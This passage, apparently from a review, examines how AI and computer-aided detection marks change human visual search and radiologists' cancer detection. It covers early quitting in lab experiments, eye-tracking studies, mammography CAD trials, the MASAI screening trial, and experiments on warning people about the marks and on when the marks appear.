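People whose marks were usually accurate relied on them too much. When the circle was on an L and the target was elsewhere, they found only 42% of targets, against 63% for people with no marks. People whose marks were usually inaccurate found 62%, which is no worse than having no marks. They still used the circles, because they found 84% of marked targets and found them faster than the no-mark group did.

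As in the earlier experiment, the overall scores do not show the loss. People whose marks were usually accurate found 78% of all targets and had a d′ of 2.87, compared with 63% and 2.12 for the no-mark group.

The rise from 63% to 89% at marked targets is unlikely to have come from people demanding less evidence inside a circle. If it had, they should have mistaken more circled Ls for Ts on images without a target. In the group with usually accurate marks, false alarms on these images were 4% with a circle and 6% without one, and the difference was not statistically reliable.

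The loss at unmarked targets is harder to explain from accuracy alone. People gave one answer for the whole image, so nobody can tell whether a false alarm came from a marked or an unmarked letter, and a free search does not allow the box-by-box questions that Hawkins and colleagues used. People may have looked at the unmarked T but required more evidence before reporting it, or they may never have looked at it.

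Response times support the second possibility, at least partly. Images with no target are the informative ones, because people stop searching them only when they give up.

| Time to answer correctly that there is no target | Circle on an L | No circle |
|---|---|---|
| Marks usually right | 3,282 ms | 3,534 ms |
| Marks usually wrong | 4,511 ms | 4,427 ms |
| No marks (same images, without circles) | 4,448 ms | 4,379 ms |

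People whose marks were usually accurate gave up more than a second sooner than people with no marks when a circle was on an L. They were also about 850 milliseconds faster on images without a circle, so most of the difference came from a general change in how they searched. The circle itself accounted for about another 250 milliseconds. People whose marks were usually inaccurate searched for about as long as people with no marks.

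Usually accurate marks may speed up search in general by leading people to expect targets quickly. People who receive no feedback do not know how many targets they have missed, but they do know how quickly they found the others. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, found that this speed influences when people give up. People with usually accurate marks found marked targets in about 1.5 seconds, while the no-mark group needed about 3.3 seconds to find a target. If the faster finds led them to expect targets quickly, they would stop sooner on every image, including those without marks.

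These results do not fit the fixed-budget account, which predicts that total time stays the same. Moher and colleagues point out that some images in the 2012 experiments had several marks, which makes the times hard to compare. Observers in those experiments may have stopped searching the rest of the image early but spent the saved time checking extra marks, so the total would look unchanged. Both accounts predict that observers examine an unmarked target less, so detection rates can't show which is right. Telling them apart would take an experiment that varied the number of false marks while keeping the marks' reliability the same.

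### What happens when people stop early

Moher and colleagues did not track people's eyes, but Shaikh, Mbithi and colleagues (2025) later did so for the version with an irrelevant red bar, in *Distractor avoidance and early quitting in visual search*. The 40 people they analysed missed 6.5% of targets with the red bar present and 4.2% without it. When there was no target, people gave up 76 milliseconds sooner with the bar present and covered about 6% less of the screen.

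After the first eye movement, people looked at the red bar less often than at an ordinary bar, although the researchers had expected it to attract their gaze. This avoidance accounted for part of the fall in coverage, but by itself it would not cause a miss, since the red bar was never the target. But people's eyes also stopped less often between the bars, where they might have noticed a target nearby.

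Shaikh and colleagues also divided the misses into search errors, where the person never looked at the target, and decision errors, where they looked at it but did not report it. Both kinds became more common when the red bar was present, so a distraction can stop people from recognising a target they look at, as well as from looking at it. The researchers suggest that suppressing the red bar uses up working memory, though they did not test this.

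Researchers also disagree about whether "quitting" is the right description. In the standard account, the distraction lowers the amount of evidence people need before they answer that there is no target. Becker, Moher and colleagues (2025), in *Salient distractors influence information accrual rather than quitting threshold in visual search*, argue that this threshold stays the same and that the distraction adds to the evidence. They propose that each non-target a person inspects counts slightly towards "absent", and that a very conspicuous one counts for much more.

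They tested this by changing the angle of the red bar. A tilted red bar, which resembled the other non-targets, had the usual effect of more misses and faster "absent" answers. With an upright red bar, which resembled the target in everything but colour and size, people took longer to answer "absent". They also missed fewer targets than with no red bar in the first of two experiments, but not in the second. The angle should not have mattered if every conspicuous object lowered the threshold.

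A person who checks a circled letter and finds an L may also treat this as strong evidence that there is no T anywhere. What people had learned about the marks must have mattered, not just how conspicuous the circles were, because the circles looked identical in the two groups that Moher and colleagues compared, and only the group with usually accurate marks stopped early.

### Is it rational to stop early?

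Stopping early can be reasonable. The review *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* explains that a person deciding when to stop has to weigh the time saved against the chance of missing the target. If the marks are good, a mark on a non-target suggests that there is no target, so further search is less likely to find one.

How much less likely follows from the design of the 2024 experiment. Each person saw 300 images, on average divided as follows:

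| | Marks usually right | Marks usually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Circle on the target | 75 | 25 |
| Circle on an L, target elsewhere | 25 | 75 |
| Circle on an L, no target | 100 | 100 |
| No circle, no target | 100 | 100 |

Suppose someone checks the circled letter and correctly decides that it is an L. That leaves only the images in the second and third rows. The probability that there is a target elsewhere is then:

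marks usually right: 25 / (25 + 100) = 20%

marks usually wrong: 75 / (75 + 100) = 43%

Without marks, the probability at the start of a search is 33%. A rejected mark therefore lowers the chance of finding a target if the marks are usually right, and raises it if they are usually wrong.

There are 11 other letters, so the next one a person checks has a 1.8% chance of being the T in the first case and a 3.9% chance in the second. For someone in the no-mark group starting an image, the chance is 2.8%. Each check of an unmarked letter is therefore about a third less likely to find the T for people with good marks than for people with none, so they have some reason to check fewer letters.

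The participants had a fair idea of these odds. At the end, the researchers asked them how likely it was that a target was elsewhere when the circle was on a non-target. The average answers were 23% in the group with usually accurate marks and 37% in the other group, and the correct values were 20% and 43%. Moher and colleagues instead compare the answers with 12.5% and 37.5%, which are shares of all images with a circle, including those where the circle was on the target.

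Their searching matched the odds less closely. After rejecting a circled letter, people with usually inaccurate marks should have searched longer than the no-mark group, because a target elsewhere had become more likely, but they took about the same time and found about the same share of targets. In both groups with marks, an image without a circle never contained a target, so someone who had worked this out could have answered "absent" immediately. But people with usually accurate marks guessed that 18% of such images had a target, and spent longer on them than on images with a circle.

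Other evidence suggests that people are not precise about when to stop. In *Excessive Searching in Visual Search*, Hunt, Nowakowska and colleagues found no relationship between how much people gained from a long look and how much longer they searched before giving up. *Emphasizing responder speed or accuracy modulates but does not abolish* reports that asking people to favour speed or accuracy changes the size of the early-quitting effect but does not remove it.

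Even a perfectly informed searcher would need to know how much a missed target matters to decide how long to search, and the experiment did not specify this. Compared with the no-mark group, people with usually accurate marks saved about 200 seconds over the 200 images without a target, but missed about five more of the 25 unmarked targets. That is about one extra miss for every 40 seconds saved, which seems reasonable for someone looking for letters in an online study but would not be if the target were a tumour or a serious security flaw.

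The same calculation applies to the 2012 experiments. Half of those images had a target, and the software marked three quarters of the targets. If false marks were equally common on images with and without a target, the chance that an image had a target fell from 50% to 20% once an observer had rejected all its marks. A searcher who reacts to such a drop is using the hint sensibly, but will still miss more of the unmarked targets than someone who has no hint. Over-reliance, as measured here, therefore does not imply bad reasoning.

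### Limits of the simulations

The people in these experiments were not trained to read medical images, and missing a letter did no harm. Practising radiologists may behave differently, though the same kind of loss has appeared with more realistic images. In Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), people searching mammograms were also more likely to get a mass wrong when it fell outside the software's prompt.

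Targets were also far more common than in practice. Between a third and a half of the images contained one, whereas breast screening finds one to three tumours per 1,000 cases. *Worse in real life* (Drew, Guthrie and Reback, 2020) compared frequent and infrequent targets in an artificial task modelled on mammography. Ordinary marks reduced detection of unmarked targets more when targets were rare. Rare targets also make it more tempting to stop searching once the marks have been checked. If three cases in 1,000 have a tumour and the software marks three quarters of those tumours, then among cases where the reader has correctly dismissed every mark, fewer than one in 1,000 still has a tumour to find.

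Early quitting may not appear in every version of the task. Moher and colleagues describe an experiment by Russell and Kunar in which most of the data came from sessions where only 2% of images had a target. People answered faster with no mark than with a mark on a non-target, the reverse of the pattern in the 2024 experiment. Moher's group suspects that the results differ because people had learned different probabilities, but no experiment has yet shown this directly.

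The marks in these main experiments were visible from the start. As Matsumoto and colleagues note, software that shows marks only after a first reading leaves the reader's usual search intact, so the results may not apply to it.

The simulated software also made its errors at random, so the targets without a circle in the 2024 experiment were no harder to see than the others. Real software may well miss the same faint or unusual targets that people find difficult. Unmarked targets would then be harder to find even without the marks, and a simple comparison of marked and unmarked targets would exaggerate the harm the marks do. Moher and colleagues suggest that the actual harm could also be greater, because readers would search least carefully for the targets that are hardest to find.

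Finally, each image in the 2024 experiment had at most one target, so a person who found it had finished the task. A code change or an X-ray can contain several problems, and a reviewer who finds the marked one still has to look for the rest. Radiologists have long known that finding one abnormality makes people more likely to miss another, an effect they call satisfaction of search. Its cause is disputed. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021), a review, found mixed evidence that people stop too soon. Some results suggested instead that after the first find, people look for similar targets, or that the first find takes up attention and memory they need for the second.

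Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, provide stronger evidence that people stop searching too soon. They hid faint faces in pictures of forests and asked people to find all of them, at an average of 30 seconds per picture. Both untrained people and radiologists were more likely to miss a faint face if the picture also contained an obvious one. The people who stopped soonest after finding the obvious face missed the most. An entirely correct location hint could have a similar effect, because the reviewer would find a first fault quickly and might then stop looking. Neither of the main experiments with simulated marks could detect this, since they measured the loss only when the mark had missed the target.

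## Radiologists reading with AI marks

Unlike the volunteers in the simulations, radiologists have years of practice and their own search routines, which might protect them from relying too much on marks. Eye-tracking studies show how marks affect radiologists' search, and screening programmes have recorded patient outcomes.

In medical papers, "sensitivity" is the share of cancers a reader catches, which is the detection rate here. "Specificity" is the share of healthy cases a reader clears, or 100% minus the false-alarm rate. In breast screening, raising an alarm means recalling the woman for further tests.

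### More time on the lesion, less on the rest of the breast

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 12 breast-screening radiologists. Each radiologist read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without a commercial AI system. The system scores regions from 1 to 100 for suspicion. According to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, it marks calcium deposits with a diamond and soft-tissue lesions with a circle, and shows the highest scores in red. Each mark therefore gives the radiologist both a location and a graded hint about the verdict.

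The main measure was the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw this curve, researchers take a reader's suspicion ratings and apply every possible threshold for an alarm, from the strictest to the most lenient. They plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at each threshold, and the AUC is the area beneath the resulting curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen cancer case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy case, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC covers all thresholds, so a reader can't raise it just by becoming more willing to recall women. If the evidence follows two equally wide bell curves, it corresponds directly to d′:

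AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

Here Φ is the reverse of z and converts a position on the bell curve back into a proportion.

With AI support, the mean AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97, equivalent to d′ rising from about 2.1 to 2.7. Given 100 pairs of one cancer case and one healthy case, readers would rank about three pairs in the wrong order with AI, compared with seven without it. In 900 readings of cancer cases, the radiologists caught 735 cancers without AI and 785 with it. In 900 readings of healthy cases, false alarms fell from 99 to 80. Neither the rise in detections nor the fall in false alarms was statistically reliable on its own, but both suggest better discrimination with little change in criterion.

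Better discrimination does not by itself show that the radiologists examined the images differently, because the AI's scores are also evidence. A radiologist with a d′ of 2 who combined their own impression with the score of an equally good AI that made unrelated errors could reach a d′ of 2.8 without looking at any additional spots.

Gaze records show that with AI marks, radiologists looked at the lesion for longer (5.4 seconds, up from 4.4) and at less of the breast area (9.5%, down from 11.1%). Total reading time was about 30 seconds with or without the marks, so the pattern fits the fixed budget that Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe proposed.

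There was no evidence that the radiologists reached the lesion sooner with AI. They first looked at it after 3.4 seconds without AI and 3.8 seconds with AI. The laboratory observers, by contrast, had reached marked letters much earlier than unmarked ones. The marks seem to have kept the radiologists' eyes on lesions without drawing them there faster. Gommers told RSNA that low scores probably reassured readers and helped them move on, while high scores prompted a second, more careful look.

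Gommers and colleagues describe this as a more efficient search. They may be right, since without AI the radiologists caught 82% of the cancers while looking directly at only a ninth of the breast area, so much of the tissue evidently did not need a direct look. But the average over all 75 cancers can't show whether the radiologists became worse at finding those the AI scored low or marked in the wrong place.

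### Chest X-rays and the opposite change in coverage

Matsumoto and colleagues found that coverage rose with marks. Their three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, of which 120 showed a single nodule or mass. The marks were boxes imitating software that is right 80% of the time, and the radiologists knew this figure. A box correctly surrounded 96 of the lesions. Of the other 24, 12 were on images with no box and 12 were on images with a misplaced box. A false box appeared on 12 of the 60 healthy images.

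| Change with marks | Mammograms (Gommers and colleagues) | Chest X-rays (Matsumoto and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | No reliable change | 4.9 seconds longer |
| Time on the lesion | 1.0 second longer | 1.3 seconds longer |
| First look at the lesion | No reliable change | 1.3 seconds sooner |
| Coverage | 1.6 points lower | 10.5 points higher |

The order of the sessions may explain some of the difference. All three radiologists read the images with boxes first and without boxes at least two weeks later. By the second session they knew the task, which alone may have led them to read faster and less thoroughly. This could account for the longer reading times and higher coverage with boxes. It does not easily explain why they reached the lesion sooner with boxes, since practice should have helped them reach it faster in the second session.

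The results also depend on which images were studied. Matsumoto and colleagues analysed gaze only for the 96 correctly marked lesions, so their figures apply only to correct hints. Half of the women in the mammogram study had no cancer, and a low score gave readers a reason to search those images lightly.

The two studies also measured coverage differently. Gommers and colleagues counted the area within 2.5 degrees of each point where the eyes rested. Matsumoto and colleagues divided the lungs into small squares and counted each one the gaze crossed, with a margin of about one degree. A reader who looks back and forth between a box and the rest of the lung crosses many squares without stopping in them. This helps explain why coverage was around 10% in the Gommers study and between 47% and 86% in the Matsumoto study.

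Matsumoto and colleagues suggest that the effect of marks depends on the type of image and the task, and they describe their readers' pattern as "find fast, verify thoroughly". They may be right, but their study is weak evidence that boxes widen a search because of its fixed order and the way it measured coverage.

The same study contains a clearer warning about unmarked lesions. Its accuracy figures make it possible to work out how many lesions each radiologist found with and without a correct box:

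| Lesions found | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 lesions with a correct box, boxes shown | 80 | 95 | 82 |
| Same lesions, boxes hidden | 67 | 79 | 61 |
| 24 lesions without a correct box, boxes shown | 17 | 2 | 13 |
| Same lesions, boxes hidden | 14 | 16 | 11 |

Radiologist 2 found 16 of the 24 lesions unaided but only two when the boxes were shown. This radiologist also flagged ten of the 12 healthy images when they had a false box, and five of them without it. In effect, the radiologist followed the boxes. The other two radiologists found slightly more of these lesions in the session with boxes.

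Yet on the correctly marked images, Radiologist 2's median coverage was higher with boxes (53%) than without them (47%). So a radiologist can cover more of an image when the boxes are right and still rely on them too much when they are wrong.

### Polyps in a moving image

In CT colonography, software turns a CT scan into a moving view through the inside of the bowel, and the reader watches for polyps. An overlooked polyp soon leaves the screen, so a mark that draws the reader's eyes a little sooner may matter more than on a still image.

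AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes an eye-tracking study by Helbren, Halligan and colleagues. In the study, 17 experienced and 25 inexperienced readers viewed 15 recorded examinations, each with and without a CAD mark. Readers' eyes began to follow the polyp after a median of 0.48 seconds with the mark and 0.58 seconds without it. Correct identifications rose from 74% to 87% with the mark.

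Both experienced and inexperienced readers found more polyps with CAD, but the marks held inexperienced readers' gaze for longer and distracted them more. Halligan suggested that experienced readers may scan the whole surface more carefully because they know the software misses polyps. The researchers raised the possibility that a mark on one polyp would make readers miss another, but the study could not test this because each video contained only one polyp.

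### Cancers that the software did not mark

The most direct evidence of harm from older CAD came from a follow-up to a British trial in which marks had made no difference on average. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) used 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, and deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed. The software had marked ten of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place in 11, and put no marks on the other nine. Twenty readers from the trial saw the cases with the marks. They did surprisingly badly, so the researchers showed the same cases without marks to 19 other readers to check whether the cases were simply difficult.

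| Women recalled | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with marks | 8% | 13% |
| Healthy, no marks | 6% | 12% |

Readers using CAD recalled less than half as many of the cancers it left unmarked as readers without CAD did. Six of the 30 cancers may have been invisible on the mammogram, but the gap remained when the researchers excluded them. Readers using CAD then recalled 33% of the cancers, and readers without it recalled 54%.

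Readers with CAD also recalled fewer healthy cases, which suggests a higher criterion. On images where the only marks were in the wrong place, d′ was 1.54 without CAD and 1.48 with it, while the criterion rose from 0.36 to 0.67. Greater reluctance to recall could explain almost all of the drop in cancers recalled on those images. On images with no marks, it could have lowered recall of cancers from 46% to about 32%, but recall fell to 21%. Since d′ also fell, from 1.07 to 0.75, these readers may have had poorer evidence as well, although nine cancers are too few to be sure.

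Alberdi and colleagues propose two mechanisms that match this division. Readers may have searched less thoroughly when there were no marks, or they may have noticed something ambiguous and taken the lack of a mark as reassurance. In the second case, the reader examined the cancer and then dismissed it. The researchers did not track where readers looked, so they could not tell how often each happened.

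Another weakness is that the two groups contained different people, who could not be randomly assigned because the researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Readers with CAD also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers, though that difference was not statistically significant. Part of the gap may therefore come from one group being more cautious.

A more recent study avoided this problem by having the same people read with and without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes its results for ten British breast-screening readers and 60 examinations. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their gaze changed only when the AI's prompts were incorrect, which suggests some of the harm arose during the search and not just in the final decision. But the study was small and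 included far more AI errors than a reader would meet in practice.

### Effects that cancel out

The original British trial also had each of its 50 readers see every case with and without CAD, in random order. In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) went back to the paper forms on which readers had drawn what they saw. This let them check whether a reader had noticed the cancer itself, not only whether the reader had recalled the woman for further tests. They examined 2,889 reports on 59 cancers and focused on the 45 cancers that at least one reader had missed.

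| Change when readers could see the software's marks | Reader noted the feature | Reader rated it suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer features with a correct mark | +1.6 points | +2.0 points |
| Cancer features without a correct mark | −4.7 points | −3.7 points |
| Harmless features with a mark | +12.3 points | +4.9 points |

For noting a feature, the loss at unmarked features was nearly three times the gain at marked ones. For rating a feature suspicious, it was almost twice the gain. But 48 features had a correct mark and only 34 did not, so the average change was close to zero. This is why the trial could find no effect of CAD even though the readers had responded to the marks. The losses are much smaller than those in the 2004 study. They are probably a better guide to that software's effect on trained readers, because the same people read in both conditions.

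The last row of the table suggests that marks changed both what readers examined and how they judged it. When the software marked a harmless feature, readers often noted it on the form but did not rate it as suspicious. Presumably the mark led them to look at the feature, and they then rejected it. In other cases they did rate it as suspicious, perhaps because the mark lowered the amount of evidence they required at that spot.

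The forms also showed that about one in seven recalls of women with these cancers was for the wrong feature. The number was 196 both with and without CAD. A study that counts recalled cancers would count all of them as found by the reader.

Average figures can also hide differences between readers. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed the trial by how well each reader could tell cancers from healthy cases. CAD raised the detection rate of the 44 weaker readers by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers. It lowered the rate of the six best readers by 14.5 points on the 15 harder cancers, most of which the software had failed to mark correctly. The best readers had the most to lose on these cancers because they could often find them without CAD. However, the researchers chose the cutoffs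 after looking at the data, and six readers is a very small group.

### CAD in everyday screening

Marks sometimes make readers less cautious. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a 2003 experiment with 19 radiologists. The cases included mammograms that screening had passed as normal, from women later found to have cancer. With CAD, the radiologists' detection rate rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, but their false-alarm rate also rose from 16.9% to 23.9%. Their ability to tell cancers from normal cases barely changed, with a d′ of 0.50 without marks and 0.51 with them. The detection rate alone would have made CAD look useful, but the readers had only become more willing to recall women.

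CAD spread widely in the United States before researchers had settled whether it helped. According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, the Food and Drug Administration approved it for mammography in 1998, Medicare was paying for it by 2002, and radiologists used it for 74% of mammograms in 2008.

Fenton and colleagues studied computer-aided detection (CAD) in ordinary clinics in *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (2011), which covers 684,956 women and more than 1.6 million mammograms. The mammograms came from 90 facilities in seven states between 1998 and 2006, and 25 of the facilities adopted CAD during that time (Imaging Technology News). According to Yee's summary, *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (2011), readers using CAD recalled more healthy women, and a smaller share of the women they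 recalled had cancer. They detected invasive cancer at a similar rate with and without CAD, and the tumours they found with it were no smaller or less advanced.

Clinics chose whether to adopt CAD, so other differences between clinics or periods could have contributed to the result. But the number of false marks makes the result plausible. The software in the British trial placed about two marks on each case. If five women in every 1,000 have cancer, a reader would see around 2,000 marks for every five cancers. Almost all of these marks would take time to check and could cause a false alarm, and a reader who learned to ignore them would lose the benefit of the few correct ones.

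These results concern film mammograms and the software of that period. Modern AI places fewer unnecessary marks and performs much better on its own, so Fenton and colleagues' findings can't establish how it affects radiologists.

### Screening trials with modern AI

A screening programme can use AI to mark regions, sort cases or serve as an additional reader. Only marks give the radiologist a location hint. Sorting can change how many people read a case, and an independent AI reader can flag a case without influencing the radiologist's first reading.

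The Swedish MASAI trial used AI both to sort mammograms and to mark suspicious findings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results for nearly 106,000 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software first gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious findings for them.

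| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are found between screening rounds, after a mammogram that was read as normal, and they include cancers that readers missed. If AI had made radiologists neglect unmarked cancers on a large scale, interval cancers should have become more common. They did not, although the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

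The AI group therefore had a higher detection rate with no more false alarms, so the programme as a whole discriminated better. Sánchez notes that the trial also cut readings by 44%. Most of that reduction must come from sorting. If every examination would otherwise have had two readings, a 44% cut means about 88% had only one.

The trial can't show how much the marks contributed to the higher detection rate. The risk score alone may have made radiologists more careful with high-risk cases, and the second reading concentrated effort on them. The marks may have helped radiologists find lesions, or may have done some harm that the other changes outweighed. To isolate the marks' effect, a trial would have to sort cases the same way in both groups and show the marks in only one group.

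Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used AI as an independent reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so it could not distract them during their first reading. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The study found that adding the AI improved on conventional reading. This is evidence that AI detects cancers that people miss, but the study did not test whether marks improve a person's search.

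Results from routine use are also favourable. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites two studies without random assignment in which AI-supported reading found 17% and 18% more cancers. In both, a larger share of the recalled women had cancer. These gains again reflect whole screening arrangements, and clinics or radiologists that choose to use AI may differ from those that do not.

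Modern software still leaves some cancers unmarked. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* used a current AI model to examine 46 interval cancers on tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces a stack of thin image slices. The model marked the right place in 16 cases and the wrong place in 11, and gave the other 19 examinations low risk scores. These cases are much harder than ordinary ones, because screening had already missed all of the cancers, and reviewers who knew where to look judged that 19 of the 46 had shown no sign on the earlier images. But the AI's mark is often missing or wrong for the cancers that a radiologist is likely to overlook.

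## Warnings, timing and messages without a location

A mark on a mammogram shows the reader where to look and suggests that something is wrong. It also appears at a particular moment, and the reader has some idea of how far to trust it. Melina Kunar's group at the University of Warwick varied these features separately, which helps show how each contributes to errors.

The group's participants had no medical training. They searched mammograms of healthy breasts, some of which had a real cancer pasted in, and said whether a cancer was present. In the experiments with marks, a red box surrounded 60% of the cancers. Another 20% had a box in the wrong place, and the last 20% had no box. A quarter of the images without a cancer also had a box. The group did not record gaze in any of the experiments below.

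The share of boxes that surround a cancer depends on prevalence, which is the share of images that contain a cancer. When half of the images contain one, 57% of the boxes surround a cancer. This falls to 20% when only 10% of the images contain one, because there are many more healthy images on which false boxes can appear. Even at that lower prevalence, an image with a box has a 26% chance of containing a cancer somewhere, compared with 3% for an image without a box.

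### Warning people about the marks

In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) ran three experiments with 40 people each. In each one, half read about the benefits of the marks and half about their drawbacks.

In the first experiment, half of the images contained a mass, which could be cancerous or benign. The warning told people in one sentence that the marks were "likely to cause you to miss a cancer" if used incorrectly. It made no reliable difference to misses, false alarms, sensitivity (d′) or criterion. Both groups missed the fewest masses when the box was in the right place and the most when it was in the wrong place, and both raised more false alarms on healthy images that had a box.

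People who reported a mass also had to say whether it was cancerous. They mistook more cancers for benign masses when the box was somewhere else. This suggests a misplaced box can change how people judge something they have already found, perhaps because an unmarked mass seems less worrying. But people did not have to point to the mass, so some may have been describing harmless tissue inside the box. Kunar and Watson note that the effect has appeared in only some of their group's experiments.

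The second experiment used much stronger messages and only cancerous masses, which again appeared on half of the images. One group read that the marks were accurate and should be used. The other group read that the marks were often wrong and that people who relied on them did not search properly. They then read the instruction "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them".

This time the warned group did better when the box was wrong. They missed fewer cancers outside the box and raised fewer false alarms on healthy images with a box, and they found correctly marked cancers about as often as the other group. The evidence for each improvement is weak, since the results were only about twice as likely if the messages had an effect as if they had none. There is much stronger evidence that the warned group had a higher d′ on images with a wrong box, meaning they were better at telling cancers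 from healthy tissue. Those results were 36 times as likely if the messages had an effect. The criterion did not differ between the groups, so greater caution does not explain the higher d′.

Kunar and Watson had predicted that a warning would make people search more thoroughly. The warned group spent no longer searching, averaging 1.6 seconds per image compared with 1.7 for the other group. They may still have searched more thoroughly by spending less of that time on the box and more on the rest of the breast, but only gaze records could confirm this.

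Wrong boxes still caused errors in the warned group. Kunar and Watson think that a bright red box captures attention whatever people intend. They also consider the possibility that people learned from experience that the boxes were often right. More than half of the boxes in this experiment surrounded a cancer, so ignoring them all would have been a mistake.

The design also makes the benefit of the warning hard to measure. Every participant read either a warning or an encouragement, so part of the difference may be due to the encouragement making the other group rely on the boxes more. There was also no group without boxes, so the experiment can't show whether the warned group still made more errors than it would have without them.

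In the third experiment, only 100 of 1,000 images contained a cancer. The strong warning again reduced false alarms on healthy images with a box, but it did not reliably reduce misses. People searching for rare targets tend to stop early and demand more evidence, and Kunar and Watson conclude that the warning was not enough to counter this. Cancers are much rarer than this in screening, so a warning might spare some healthy women a recall without helping readers find the cancers the software missed.

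### Showing the marks later

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) tested whether marks work better when they appear after a first, unaided search. Each of its two experiments had 20 participants, and 10% of the images contained cancers. Every participant read 1,000 images with the marks visible from the start and another 1,000 with the marks available only after a first answer. In one experiment, participants could ask to see the mark, if there was one, after giving that answer. In the other, they were always shown it and then confirmed or changed their answer.

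| Comparison | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Marks from the start / on request | 26% / 32% | 30% / 17% |
| Marks from the start / after an unaided search | 29% / 21% | No reliable difference |

Showing the marks after an unaided search reduced misses overall, because people missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place. When the box was in the right place, they missed more cancers with late marks (11%) than with marks from the start (6%). Kunar suggests that people who had already answered "no cancer" were reluctant to change their minds, even with a box around the cancer.

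Whether marks should appear from the start or later therefore depends on how often the software marks cancers correctly. If the overall figures count every cancer equally, people missed about 64% of the cancers without a correct mark when marks were there from the start, and about 36% when marks came later. At those rates, showing marks later would lead to fewer misses only if the software correctly marked less than about 85% of cancers. If the overall figures are instead simple averages of the results for correct, misplaced and missing marks, the threshold would be about 74%.

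The reason late marks helped when they were in the wrong place is less clear. People spent 1,253 milliseconds on the first look and only 519 on the second, so they probably did not search the image again. Kunar thinks they trusted the software to have noticed something they had missed. If so, some of them gave the right answer because of a box around healthy tissue. But this trust should also have produced more false alarms on healthy images with a box, and there was no reliable increase. A simpler explanation is that people found the cancer before the misplaced box could draw their attention away. The study cannot confirm either explanation because people did not indicate where they thought the cancer was.

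### The safety-net objection

Readers who know that marks are coming may search less carefully before they appear. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* with 52 people who had no medical training and who searched artificial images for clusters of tiny calcium deposits. Eye tracking of 48 participants showed that they covered less of the image before the marks appeared than they did when no marks would follow.

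Kunar replies that people still missed fewer cancers when they searched before seeing the marks than when the marks were there from the start. This doesn't answer the objection that the first search is worse than a search with no marks at all, because Kunar did not include a condition without marks. The eye-tracking experiment gives more direct evidence. Its participants found more of the marked clusters with the marks than without them, and there was no reliable difference for the unmarked clusters. There was therefore a safety-net effect on coverage, but no clear sign that it led people to miss more.

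Interpreting an image before seeing the AI's hint does not fully protect people from a wrong hint either. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays and then saw an AI's heat map and its yes-or-no verdict. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong.

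### Marks on request

In Kunar's experiment, people asked to see the marks on only 34% of images. They asked about as often whether or not there was a cancer, so they were not saving their requests for the images where a mark could help most. Kunar discarded 14% of the responses, mostly because people had answered within a fifth of a second, so some may also have been rushing.

Trained readers have done better with this arrangement. AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* describes a study by Hupse and colleagues in which readers clicked on a region to see whether the software had marked it. The readers found 73 of 80 cancers this way and 67 of 80 with ordinary marks. Kunar points out that cancers were common in that study.

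Unlike an ordinary mark, a mark on request can only appear at a place the person has already noticed. In *Suspicious minds*, Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020) tracked the eyes of untrained people who could click on a spot to reveal a mark and a confidence score. Coverage was about 65% without marks and 66% with them, and detection rates were 67% and 66%, respectively. The marks did not lead people to clusters they had overlooked.

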